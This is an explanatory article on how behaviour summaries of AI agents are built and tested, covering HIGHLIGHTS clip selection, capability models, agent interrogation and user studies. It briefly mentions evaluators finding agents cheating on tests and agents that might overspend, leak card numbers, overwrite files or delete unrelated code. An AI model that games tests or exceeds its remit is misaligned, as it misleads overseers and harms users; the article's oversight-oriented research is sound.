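# Summarising an AI agent's behaviour: how broad summaries are made, tested and read

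## What a behaviour summary is

A behaviour summary is a short account of what an AI agent generally does, or can do, across many situations. An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in an environment, such as a program that plays a video game, a robot vacuum cleaner, or a language model that edits files and runs commands to fix a bug. People want such summaries when they have to choose between agents, work alongside one, or decide how much to let it do on its own. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) gave these reasons in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, which presented the problem to other researchers. They added that fully specifying what an agent does in every situation is usually impractical because there are too many situations.

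### The basic terms, in one small game

*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) uses a small game in the style of *The Legend of Zelda*, in which an AI agent plays the hero, Link. Link stands on a grid with a key, a door and a monster called Ganon. Link has to defeat Ganon and pick up the key, in either order, and then leave by the door. Ganon never moves, but Link loses if he walks into Ganon's cell.

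The state is the agent's situation at one moment: where Link stands and which way he faces, where the walls are, whether Ganon is alive, and whether Link has the key. A primitive action is the smallest step the agent can take, which in this game is a keystroke. W, A, S and D turn or move Link up, left, down and right. E picks up the key when Link is beside it, and defeats Ganon when Link is beside and facing him.

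A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each state. Verma and colleagues write it as a function from states to actions that leads towards some goal, such as having the key. A policy can be a neural network, a hand-written program, or a search that works out a route while the agent is running. They tried their method on agents with hand-written policies and on agents that search. A trajectory is the ordered record of states and actions in one run.

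Even this toy example has a lot of states. On a grid with 30 open cells, Link, Ganon, the key and the door can be placed in four different cells in 30 × 29 × 28 × 27 = 657,720 ways. Link can face four directions in each, which makes about 2.6 million states for a single layout of walls. A table of the policy would need a line for each state.

Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number that the agent receives after an action. The experiments in *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) use a version of Pac-Man in which eating a small pellet earns 10 points and eating a ghost earns 200. A Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy from then on.

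The agents in the Zelda-like game pursue goals and collect no rewards, so the point values in this example are invented. Suppose the agent earns 100 points for escaping, loses 100 for walking into Ganon, and loses 1 for every keystroke. Link already has the key and stands just to the left of Ganon, facing him. Once Ganon is gone, the agent needs six more keystrokes to escape.

- Pressing E defeats Ganon, and the Q-value is 100 − 7 = 93.
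- Pressing W only turns Link to face up, so the agent must press D to turn him back before it can press E. That wastes two keystrokes, and the Q-value is 91.
- Pressing D walks Link into Ganon, and the Q-value is −101.

The best and worst keys differ by 194 points. In an empty corridor, they would differ by only 2, because Link would lose one turn to the wrong key and another going back. Some methods use this gap to choose which clips to show.

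The same terms apply a little more loosely to a language-model agent. Its primitive action is a single tool call, such as opening a file. Its state includes the conversation so far and any files, web pages or programs it is working on. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts one output of the model, including its reasoning, message and tool calls, as one step. The trajectory is the transcript. Transluce, a group that builds tools for studying AI systems, reports in *Analyzing long agent transcripts* that a single transcript can contain up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

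### Three things to tell a user

Suppose someone has watched the agent play for a while and wants to know more about it.

Someone might ask why Link moved left at a certain point. A good answer would be about that moment, for example that Ganon was in the cell ahead and walking into him would have lost the game. Roboticists worked on such questions well before anyone wrote about behaviour summaries. Amir and Amir mention a system by Lomas and colleagues that lets a user ask a robot "why did you turn left here?"

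One could instead explain what each key does, as Verma and colleagues did for the participants in a user study. Pressing W moves Link up one cell if he is facing up and no wall, door or key is in that cell. If something is in the way, he stays put. If he is facing left, right or down, W turns him to face up without moving him. This description is accurate, but a reader could learn all five keys from it without finding out whether the agent ever wins.

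A line from a behaviour summary would instead tell the person that the agent can defeat the monster when it stands next to it. Verma and colleagues call this line capability C4 and give its conditions and effects in full. If the monster is undefeated, the player is in cell 1, the monster is in cell 2 and the player is next to the monster, then the player can reach a state where the monster is defeated and cell 2 is empty. "Cell 1" and "cell 2" are placeholders, so the statement covers every pair of neighbouring cells on the grid. It leaves out keystrokes and which way Link faces. E works on Ganon only when Link faces him, but the agent handles the turning itself. The summary has five more lines: the agent can go next to Ganon, go next to the key, go next to the door, pick up the key, and open the door.

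A capability is a high-level result that an agent can bring about through its own planning or learning, while a primitive action is only a choice available to it. Two programs with the same actions can have very different capabilities. One that presses W, A, S, D and E at random, for example, can't be relied on to fetch the key. Verma and colleagues point out that updating an agent's algorithms can also change its capabilities without changing its actions.

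What an agent can do differs from what it usually does. Saying that an agent "can defeat the monster" leaves open whether it tends to fetch the key first or go straight for the monster. Verma and colleagues state that their method covers which problems an agent could solve, not how it would solve them, while Zhao and colleagues profile how agents tend to act. Both kinds of account are behaviour summaries, but readers should know which kind they are reading. An agent may almost never use a capability it has, so even a habit seen in a hundred runs doesn't prove that the agent couldn't act differently.

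Every summary also depends on a vocabulary, the set of concepts its author or algorithm uses to express it. The vocabulary for the Zelda-like game has seven concepts: where an object is, whether a cell is a wall, whether a cell is clear, whether Link has the key, whether he has escaped, whether Ganon is alive, and whether Link is next to something that matters. None of these concepts covers direction, so users can't learn about a problem with turning from any summary in this vocabulary.

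People also judge a summary by its faithfulness, which is the degree to which its statements are true of the agent's behaviour, and its coverage, which is the share of that behaviour it accounts for. C4 alone could be entirely faithful but have poor coverage, because a reader would learn nothing from it about keys or doors.

### Global and local explanations

Research on explainable AI has standard terms, "global" and "local", for part of this distinction. Amitai and Amir (2024), in *A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, call an explanation global if it describes the agent's overall strategy or behaviour, and local if it concerns the agent's decision in one specific state. The answer about moving left is therefore local, and the list of six capabilities is global. The guide to the keyboard is neither, because it describes the controls and would read the same for any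 agent that used them.

Explanations and summaries also usually differ in timing. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne observe that people ask for an explanation of a decision after the agent has made it, whereas a summary describes in advance what the agent is likely to do. A user can therefore read a summary before giving the agent any work.

Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and adds a target in between, which is one particular sequence of interactions between the agent and its environment. This target matters for language-model agents because "summary" often means a digest of a single transcript. Such a digest describes what happened on one occasion. A behaviour summary makes general claims, so it needs many transcripts or some other basis for them.

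Not every global explanation is a summary. Saulières counts 88 works that make the policy itself readable, often as a decision tree, which is a branching series of tests on the state that ends in an action. He places policy summaries in a separate, much smaller group, with 13 works based on recorded sequences and eight based on critical states. These groups are defined by technique, but the size of the result probably matters more to a reader. A decision tree with ten branches would work quite well as a summary, while one with five thousand may be useless for that purpose even if it reproduces the policy exactly.

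### How the idea developed

Before 2018, researchers could condense a plan for reaching one goal, and they could let users question a robot. In July 2018, two papers at a conference on autonomous agents in Stockholm proposed giving an overview of an agent's whole behaviour.

Amir and Amir turned the request into the problem of selecting *k* trajectories from recordings of the agent, with *k* small enough for a person to watch them all. Each trajectory consists of *l* consecutive states and the actions taken in them. In their experiments, *k* was 5 and *l* was 40. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne offered a research programme that divided the work into picking the states worth showing, describing them in terms that mean something to the user, and building an interface through which the user can explore further. They set out the programme again the next year in a journal article, *Summarizing agent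 strategies* (2019).

A viewer who watches five clips of an agent has to work out from them what the agent is like. Verma and colleagues (2022) use an algorithm to do this instead. It collects runs of the agent, redescribes them in the user's vocabulary, and then sets the agent further tasks to find out when each capability works. The method requires that every action has a fixed result, that the agent sees the whole state, and that there is a simulator in which to question it. Most settings where people would like to use agents don't meet these conditions, though board-like games easily do.

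Language models have since been used to write summaries, and agents built on them have been summarised too. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) converts recorded runs of game-playing agents into captions, from which a language model writes a description of the agent's strategy. Summaries of language-model agents involve far more material. Amir and Amir's algorithm searched 50 simulated games for its clips, while Zhao and colleagues gathered 345,667 trajectories from public benchmark runs and analysed 27,803 of them, from 80 models. Another language model labelled each of the 947,383 steps in the analysed trajectories.

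Government evaluators also have large amounts of text to review. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes joint work with the UK AI Security Institute and others on tools that use AI to review transcripts. CAISI has used such tools to find agents cheating on tests. Looking for cheating is closer to asking one question of every transcript than to summarising what the agents do, although the same labelled records can be used for both.

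### The forms a summary can take

There are five main forms, and the agent that plays Link could have a summary in any of them.

- A demonstration summary is a set of selected clips, perhaps one of Link closing in on Ganon and another of him at the door.
- A textual summary describes the pattern in ordinary language, for example "it fetches the key first and fights Ganon afterwards".
- A capability model is a list of results the agent can bring about, each with its conditions and effects, as in C4.
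- A graph or a set of rules reduces the policy to a few abstract situations and what the agent does in each, and *ATLAS* (2026) applies the graph form to the trajectories of language-model agents.
- A behavioural profile gives the frequency of different kinds of behaviour over many transcripts: Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, found that in 100 runs of SWE-Agent, a system that repairs software, 29.5% of the labelled behaviour was carrying out actions and 15.7% was reasoning.

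The forms often appear together. Gao and colleagues' tool divides each run into sessions, adds a written summary of what the agent did in each, and keeps the labelled passages available for users to check.

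## Choosing between a summary, a specific question and a list of actions

Someone deciding whether and how to use an agent can read a summary of its behaviour, ask about one kind of situation, or study a list of the actions it can take. These tools need different inputs and leave the user with different work to do.

| Tool | What it needs | What the user gets | What it costs the user | Where it helps most |
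|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour summary | Many runs of the agent or a simulator, and a vocabulary | Clips or general statements that cover many situations | Time to read or watch it, and the loss of detail | Choosing an agent, preparing to work beside it |
| Specific question | The question, and usually records of past runs | An answer about one action, task or kind of situation | Knowing what to ask, and asking again for each new concern | Finding a fault, checking a detail during work |
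| List of primitive actions | The agent's instruction set; to learn the details automatically, also a vocabulary and a simulator | When each action applies and what it changes | Working out what sequences of actions will achieve | Setting permissions, checking the controls |

### Asking about one kind of situation

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that answers people's questions about a robot's policy. Hayes and Shah point out that a co-worker who reads the robot's control code instead may struggle to find the parts that matter and may gain no real insight into its behaviour, especially when the policy comes from statistical learning. Their system works on controllers with hand-written rules and on those that use reinforcement learning, including deep neural networks.

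The system takes records of what the robot has done and describes the recorded states with yes-or-no features that a person would understand. To answer a "when" question, it separates the states in which the robot took the action asked about from those in which it didn't. It then looks for the shortest combination of features that distinguishes the two groups, using the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying true-or-false formulas. A template turns the resulting formula into a sentence.

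Suppose an agent in the Zelda-like game always fetches the key before it fights, and a user asks when it attacks Ganon. Three features describe each state: whether Link is next to Ganon, whether he has the key, and whether he is next to the door. In the recorded runs, the agent attacks in two kinds of state:

- Link is next to Ganon, has the key, and is next to the door.
- Link is next to Ganon, has the key, and is not next to the door.

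These differ only in the door feature, so the algorithm drops it. It keeps the key because in other recorded states Link passed Ganon without the key and didn't attack. It keeps "next to Ganon" because Link also carried the key through cells where there was nothing to attack. The answer is "I attack Ganon when I am next to Ganon and I have the key."

An agent with this habit could still have capability C4, whose conditions don't include the key, so asking the question revealed something the capability model omits. This was possible only because someone had included the key among the features. Without that feature, the attacks and non-attacks next to Ganon would have identical descriptions, and no formula could separate them.

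Adding features to be safe can require much more computation. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) use the same simplification step in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, and report that its worst-case computation grows in proportion to 3ⁿ / ln n, where n is the number of features. Going from 10 features to 20 multiplies that bound by about 45,000.

The main objection to relying on questions alone is that the user has to think of them. Amir and colleagues argue that query systems such as Hayes and Shah's demand a lot of knowledge and effort from users, and don't identify which behaviour is worth asking about. Someone could ask many sensible questions and still miss the agent's overall strategy. Even people with experience of the task may not know what to ask. Amir and colleagues give the example of a skilled driver who has never thought about many of the situations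 a self-driving car has to handle, such as a tyre exploding on a nearby car.

Verma and colleagues add that most non-experts hesitate to ask questions about new AI tools. They cite a 2017 study by Mou and Xu that compared people's first social interactions with humans and with AI, which is fairly indirect evidence about how someone would question a robot at work. They also say that newcomers often don't know which questions would reveal an agent's safe limits, and this is probably the more serious point.

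The reply to this objection is that users can ask about details that every summary leaves out. Five clips of 40 states each, the size Amir and Amir used, show at most 200 states, while even the small Zelda-like game has about 2.6 million. Amir and colleagues accept that a summary may omit the situations a particular user cares about, and they want users to be able to question the agent as well. The objection is also much weaker once the user has seen the agent do something odd, because the user then has a question to ask.

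### Listing what each action does

An algorithm can also generate the questions. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) presents the agent interrogation algorithm, which learns when each of an agent's actions applies and what it changes. It treats the agent as a black box, so the user doesn't need access to the code. The motivating example is a person who wants a robot to deliver groceries but isn't sure it can do so. The person could ask a human courier whether it's all right to carry chilled food in an ordinary bag, and the algorithm is meant to get equivalent information from the robot.

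The algorithm needs a vocabulary from the user that defines each concept. It also needs a simulator and the names of the agent's actions, with the kinds of objects each action applies to. Each query consists of a starting state and a short plan. The agent carries out the plan in the simulator, and the algorithm records how many steps the agent completed and what state it ended in.

One example is an agent that delivers packages by truck. To load a package, the truck and the package must be at the same location. Afterwards the package is in the truck and no longer at the location. Suppose a draft description of loading doesn't say that the package leaves the location, so the package is in two places at once. According to this draft, the agent could load the same package twice. When the agent tries this in the simulator, it loads the package once and stops, with the package in the truck.

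Testing every possible description would take far too long. An action may require a given fact in the vocabulary to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. The action may then make the fact true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. That gives nine combinations. The algorithm excludes two as redundant, those in which the action makes a fact true when it already had to be true, or false when it already had to be false. Seven remain for each pair of fact and action, so two actions and five facts allow 7¹⁰ possible descriptions, or about 280 million.

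The algorithm instead settles one detail at a time, such as whether the package has to be at the location before loading:

1. It writes three partial descriptions, in which the package must be there, must not be there, or can be anywhere.
2. It takes two of these and uses a planning program to find a starting state and a plan for which they predict different results.
3. It runs the plan on the agent and discards a description whose prediction turns out wrong.
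4. It repeats this for the other pairs, then moves on to the next detail.

Each partial description covers all the fuller ones that contain it, so discarding one removes three candidates at the next level of detail, nine at the level after that, and so on. If the agent can't finish the plan, perhaps because of a condition the algorithm hasn't considered yet, the algorithm discards neither description. It finds a stored state in which the failed action works, and varies the facts in that state to learn which ones the action depends on.

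Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten standard planning problems. The package-delivery problem has 18 facts and 6 actions. Each fact has to be settled both before and after each action, which makes 216 details (18 × 6 × 2), and the algorithm needed 68 queries to settle them. The smallest problem took 17 queries. The card game Freecell took 535, which at an average of 2.24 seconds per query is about 20 minutes. In two further tests, the agent reported its state only as a picture, so the researchers wrote image classifiers to detect each fact. The algorithm learned both agents correctly, with 201 and 252 queries.

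Verma and colleagues also compared the interrogation algorithm with FAMA, an earlier method that learns from recorded runs and doesn't choose its own tests. FAMA sometimes got close to the right answer sooner, but its accuracy kept going up and down, which made it hard to know when to stop. The interrogation algorithm always finishes, and Verma and colleagues prove that its result is equivalent to the agent's true model. The proof assumes that the agent's actions have fixed conditions and effects that can be expressed in the user's vocabulary. An error in the simulator would carry over into the list.

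### Why the keystrokes are not enough

A user learns more from a list of actions when the actions are larger. A customer would recognise "Load the truck" as a result, but not "Press W". The five keys in the Zelda-like game can make 5¹⁰ sequences of ten keystrokes, or nearly ten million. The agent's policy or planning method determines which of them it will use, and the list doesn't describe either.

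Verma and colleagues saw the effect in experiments on four games. The agents with hand-written policies often failed to get from one requested state to the next because the route didn't fit their policy, whereas the search-based agents could look for any route.

To test whether descriptions of capabilities work better than descriptions of keys, the same researchers recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned 54 to each of two groups. Everyone read the rules of the Zelda-like game. One group then read descriptions of the five keys, and the other read descriptions of the six capabilities. Participants chose a short phrase to sum up each description, and the survey used those phrases from then on.

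Each of five test questions showed two pictures of the game and asked which sequence would take Link from the first to the second, with five options. A sixth question contained its own answer, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who got it wrong. They analysed 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. (They report discarding 23 responses, although these numbers imply 24.)

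The capability group took less time on all five questions, with p below 0.05 on each, so gaps that large would be unlikely if the two kinds of description worked equally well. They also got more answers right, but the paper shows accuracy only in a chart and reports a significance test only for time.

All 43 people in the capability group picked the intended phrase for four of the six capability descriptions. For going next to the door, 91% did. For picking up the key, 84% did, and the other 16% chose "break key".

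One weakness of the comparison is that the groups chose from different answers. The keystroke group had to compare chains of more than ten keystrokes and trace them across the grid, remembering that a keystroke sometimes only turns Link round. The capability group saw plans made of phrases such as "go next to key" and "pick key". These plans are shorter because one capability replaces many keystrokes, so people would probably work through them faster even if the descriptions had taught them nothing about the agent.

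The questions were also about what Link could do to reach the second picture. Participants did not have to predict which route a particular agent would take, or say which of two agents was better. A fairer test would show both groups the same starting picture and the same set of possible end pictures, and have them say which end pictures the agent can reach. The study supports the view that people reason more easily about plans made of capabilities than about plans made of keystrokes, but it is weaker evidence that the capability group understood the agent better.

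### Summaries and questions for a team of robots

Boggess and colleagues built a summary method and a question-answering method for the same agents. The agents work in teams, such as robots that rescue victims and fight fires. Each robot follows its own policy and sees only nearby cells. The robots have no shared clock, so the records may not show which of two robots finished its task first.

The summary is a diagram of one run. Each box lists a task and the robots that completed it, and an arrow from one box to another means the first task came before the second. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, their order is uncertain.

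These diagrams are small, averaging 8 boxes and about 8 arrows for nine robots and seven tasks. A baseline method adapted from single-agent work produced graphs with 534 boxes, but each of those graphs covers 100 runs, while each small diagram covers only one. All 100 runs in this setting gave different diagrams, so showing every run would take 100 diagrams with about 800 boxes in total. The version for users shows only the three most frequent plans and the share of runs that followed each. In this setting, those three plans would cover 3% of the runs.

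The question-answering method covers when robots do a task, why they don't do it under given conditions, and what they do after it. It extends the approach of Hayes and Shah by marking which parts of an answer are uncertain. A typical answer is that task A must be complete before robots 2 and 4 can do task C, and that task B may also need to be complete. Answers can be much longer than this. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

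Boggess and colleagues tested each method on people they recruited through university mailing lists. In the summary study, 20 participants answered six questions with the new diagrams and six with the baseline. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the diagrams and 3.1 with the baseline, so even with the diagrams they got almost a third of the questions wrong. They rated the diagrams significantly higher than the baseline on only one of seven qualities, completeness.

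The explanation study had 21 participants, who made predictions after reading answers to "when", "why not" and "what" queries. They did significantly better with the new method on all three types and rated it higher on all seven qualities. Each study compared a new method with its own baseline, using different participants and test questions, and neither compared summaries with answers to questions, so the results don't show that answers help people more than summaries do. In the second study, the researchers also supplied the queries along with the answers, so participants didn't have to think of questions themselves, which critics of question-answering consider the most important difficulty.

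### Matching the tool to the decision

A user choosing between agents usually needs a summary. A list of actions may not help, because it may be identical for every candidate. Specific questions can work if the user already knows what matters, for instance whether a rescue robot will enter a building that might collapse, and asks the same question about each robot. A user without a specific concern like this needs a summary that covers a range of situations, preferably including some in which the candidates behave differently.

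Someone deciding how much autonomy to give an agent needs a list of the actions it can take as well as a summary of its behaviour. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) discusses agents built on language models that can shop for a user or run code. A shopping agent could spend too much or leak a credit card number, and an agent that runs code could overwrite family photos. A list of the agent's tools helps because it shows the limits of what the agent can do. For example, an agent without internet access can't buy anything online.

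A tool's name may not show everything an agent can do with it, though. Bansal and colleagues describe Devin, a software-engineering agent with a command line, a code editor and a web browser. A user might assume that the browser is for reading documentation, but the agent could also make purchases with it. The list of tools doesn't show how likely that is. A summary can give some idea, but it has to cover many runs because these agents vary. Bansal and colleagues note that an agent in a changing environment can take different steps each time, even when the language model's settings remove randomness from its output. The interrogation algorithm assumes that an action's conditions and effects are fixed, so it would need changes to work in such an environment.

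A person who works with an agent needs different information at different times. Before an operation, a surgeon could use a summary to learn a surgical robot's strengths and weaknesses. During a rescue, an operator who already knows roughly how the robots behave may want to ask what they will do once they have cleared the stairs. Reading a general summary at that point would waste time. But an operator who could only ask specific questions from the start of the mission would have to learn how the robots behave one answer at a time.

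A specific question is normally the best tool for finding a fault. Hayes and Shah report that their system helped non-experts diagnose faults in a robot's controller. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to fix a bug in a program. The agent might remove an unrelated feature or forget to update the tests. A summary might show that it often forgets the tests, so a reviewer would know to check them, but the summary can't show whether the agent removed a feature in this particular fix. A list of actions is useful when the fault lies in the controls. Verma and colleagues suggest rerunning the interrogation algorithm when learning or a software update changes an agent, and a user could then compare the new list with the old one.

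### Building a summary that people can question

The 2019 framework of Amir and colleagues combines summaries with questions. Its three parts are extraction, representation and interface. The running example is a human operator managing search-and-rescue robots after an earthquake.

Extraction means choosing which states to show, along with the action the agent takes in each. The designer can fix the number of states in advance, or look for the smallest set that meets some guarantee, such as covering enough of the possible situations. Amir and colleagues suggest several ways to choose. One is to favour states in which the choice of action matters a lot, while making sure they aren't all alike. A summary of a rescue robot that showed only narrow escapes from collapsing walls would leave out how it deals with fire or poor visibility. Another way is to pick the examples from which someone could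 best work out the rest of the policy.

A third, more unusual suggestion is to ask people to program their own agents for the same task. The situations their programs treat differently are ones that people think worth distinguishing, so they are good candidates for the summary.

Representation deals with the gap between the agent's view of the world and the user's. A rescue robot may act on raw readings from many sensors. Experts could help reduce these to something an operator can understand, such as a map and the likelihood of a collapse in each area. This also leaves fewer distinct states to choose from. The work takes experts time, and Amir and colleagues expect designers will need efficient ways of questioning them.

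The interface depends partly on the agent. Short videos suit a robot or a self-driving car, while an agent that gives investment advice might need text, or charts of the financial trends behind each decision. Amir and colleagues want the operator to be able to steer the summary, for example by asking for the riskiest situations or the ones that best distinguish two robots. The operator could also describe a rescue scenario and ask what a robot would do, or ask to see what happens after a clip ends.

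They also propose checking what people infer from a summary. The system could show a user a few simple examples, ask what the agent would do in a new situation, and adjust the summary if the user guesses wrong. Designers could also learn from users' questions. If many operators read the same summary and then ask what the robot does in smoke, the next version should probably show that.

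## Selecting clips that show how the agent acts

The maker of a demonstration summary chooses *k* clips, each *l* states long, from recordings of many runs. Playing the recordings from the start would be simpler, but Amir and Amir point out that much of a recording may be dull, such as an hour of a self-driving car stuck in traffic, and that viewers may stop paying attention before anything important happens. They compare their summaries to the videos scouting agencies make of athletes, but they want theirs to include failures.

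Most research has used two of the criteria already mentioned: how much the agent's choice of action matters, and how well a viewer could work out the rest of the policy from the clips.

### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, looks for important states. The importance of a state *s* is the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions available in it:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a

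The choice between two streets is unimportant if both get a driver home at about the same time, but the state just before a motorway exit is important because missing the exit can cause a long delay. Saulières traces this measure of importance to work by Clouse in 1996, and other researchers had used it to decide when one agent should advise another that is still learning.

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in a simulator and handles each state as it comes:

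1. It adds the state and the agent's action to a running record of the last *l* states, and deletes the oldest entry if the record is full.
2. It calculates the state's importance from the agent's own Q-values.
3. If the summary has fewer than *k* clips, the state gets a place. If the summary is full, the state gets a place only if it is more important than the least important state there, which it replaces. The algorithm keeps the clips in a priority queue, a list that always has its lowest-ranked item ready for removal.
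4. A few states later, it saves the running record as the clip, so the viewer sees what led up to the important state and what followed.
5. After giving a state a place, it waits for a set number of states before it considers another, which stops clips from overlapping.

In the experiments (*k* = 5, *l* = 40 and 50 simulations), the algorithm saved each clip 10 states after the important one, so a clip contained the important state, the 29 states before it and the 10 after it. The waiting period was 50 states. Because the algorithm works during the run, it doesn't have to store whole recordings.

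The waiting period can make the algorithm miss important states. Suppose it adds a mildly important state to the summary, and a far more important one follows 20 states later. The algorithm won't consider the second state, and the first clip ends too early to show it.

### An example with two clips

Suppose *k* is 2 and the agent plays Pac-Man. The Q-values below are invented.

| State | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
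|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 500 | 498 | 2 |
| Next to a power pellet | 570 | 500 | 70 |
| Ghost close behind | 500 | 40 | 460 |

The agent reaches these states in this order, with more than 50 states between them. The corridor and pellet states fill the two places first. The ghost state then replaces the corridor state, because its value, 460, is higher than the corridor's, 2.

Later a ghost chases Pac-Man through almost the same spot, and this state has an importance of 455. The pellet clip has the lowest score in the summary, 70, so HIGHLIGHTS replaces it with the new clip. The viewer will now see two nearly identical escapes and nothing about pellets.

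Amir and Amir wrote a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, to prevent this. It compares a new state with the most similar state in the summary, so it needs a measure of similarity, such as the distance between two lists of features. The new ghost state is most like the old one. Since 455 is less than 460, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV discards the new state and keeps the pellet state.

This rule can also keep a dull clip in the summary. When the first ghost state came up, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would have compared it with whichever it resembled more, the corridor or the pellet. If that was the pellet, the ghost would have replaced the pellet and the empty corridor would have stayed.

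### When a dull state scores highly

The worst action in a state may be one that the agent would never take. Amir and Amir acknowledge that this makes their measure unreliable, especially when an agent has many actions to choose from.

In the game with Link, one absurd action can greatly change a state's importance. With the invented points used earlier, the importance is 194 beside Ganon and only 2 in an empty corridor. Suppose the corridor is ten keystrokes from escape, so the best key there is worth 90. Then add a sixth key that abandons the game and loses 100 points, plus the usual 1 for a keystroke. That key is worth −101 everywhere, so the corridor's importance rises to 191. In a state one keystroke from escape, nothing can go wrong unless the agent gives up, yet its importance would be 200, higher than that of the fight with Ganon.

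Other researchers have changed the formula. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average Q-value from the best one. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, subtract the second-best Q-value in their Pac-Man study. Their version of the game has nine actions, including redundant diagonal moves that agents often ignore and always rate poorly. With the sixth key in Link's game, the three formulas give these scores:

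| Formula | Empty corridor | Beside Ganon |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 191 | 194 |
| Best minus average | 33 | 66 |
| Best minus second best | 1 | 2 |

Subtracting the average separates the two states clearly, though the absurd key still raises the corridor's score from 1.4 to 33. Subtracting the second best removes the effect of the absurd key, but the score then no longer reflects the danger that walking into Ganon would lose the game, because Link could instead turn round and back with two extra keystrokes. Subtracting the second best works better when only one action is safe, for example when ghosts block every exit but one.

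All three formulas need a list of separate actions. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) identifies this as a shared limitation of earlier methods, since a robot may be able to turn its wheels by any amount. To get around this, Huang and colleagues divided the steering range into 200 values. They also proposed a measure that doesn't need Q-values, which treats a state as critical if the policy strongly favours a few actions over the rest.

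Another worry is that the scores come from the agent itself. Amir and Amir suspect that a poorly trained agent's scores won't pick out the states people would consider important. Huang and colleagues see some value in these errors. If a car treats an empty pedestrian crossing as critical, a viewer can tell that it has learned something wrong about driving.

One study tested whether seeing a simulated car's most critical states helps people decide when to take control from it. The researchers used two cars that crashed about equally often, although one had received less training and failed in some simple traffic situations. For each car, they took the most critical 10% of 10,000 recorded states, sorted these into ten groups of similar states, and selected the most critical state from each group. Sixty people saw these selected states, random states or a minute of driving. Only those who saw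 the selected states said they would take control from the less-trained car significantly more often than from the other.

An earlier test by the same researchers, with 72 people and the game Pong, was less encouraging. People trusted an agent less after seeing it make a wrong move in a critical state, but their ratings didn't fall significantly when a critical state was missing from the set. Viewers may not notice that a clip is missing.

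Importance scores have also given misleading rankings of whole runs. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) ranked runs from throughout a simulated lunar lander's training by average importance. The top five all ran to the 1,000-step time limit, with an average reward of 117. When the researchers multiplied each state's importance by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal, the new top five averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207. The second ranking is a good way to find the agent's best runs, but a summary made only of those would leave out its failures.

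### Testing HIGHLIGHTS on Pac-Man

Amir and Amir tested whether their summaries help people choose between agents. They trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk watched summaries of two agents, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

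In the first experiment, 40 participants compared every pair of agents using three kinds of summary. One kind came from HIGHLIGHTS, and "Random" summaries used clips from random points in the runs. "First" summaries used the first clips of the agent's play, as if the viewer had watched from the start until time ran out.

The paper shows the share of correct choices only in a chart, but it reports the differences as odds ratios. The odds are the number of correct choices for each wrong one. The odds with HIGHLIGHTS were 2.38 times as high as with Random and 12.09 times as high as with First. If people had chosen correctly half the time with Random, a ratio of 2.38 would mean they chose correctly about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

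The advantage over Random was significant only when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. Amir and Amir think the two weaker agents were too similar to tell apart with any summary, while the weakest and strongest were easy to tell apart even from random clips. The First summaries were especially misleading when people compared those last two. The strongest agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and some participants expected it to lose.

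The second experiment had 48 participants and replaced First with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Both algorithms beat Random, with odds ratios of 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The two algorithms differed significantly only on the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, where the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Participants often explained their choices by saying they had seen the weaker agent get caught by a ghost, or the stronger one eat ghosts. Part of the gap may be chance, because this group did worse with HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair than the first group had, but the difference remained significant when Amir and Amir combined the HIGHLIGHTS results from both experiments.

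Participants also compared two summaries of the same agent and rated which was more helpful on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant HIGHLIGHTS was much better. The median rating was 6 against First and 5 against Random, but the preference was statistically significant only for the strongest agent. Against HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the median was a neutral 4 for the strongest agent and 3 for the 400-game agent, a slight preference for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV that wasn't significant.

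People's confidence didn't always match their accuracy. In the first experiment, participants judged the 400-game and 2,000-game agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with Random, but were no more confident in their answers. Amir and Amir suggest that people who watch a short summary may not realise what is missing from it.

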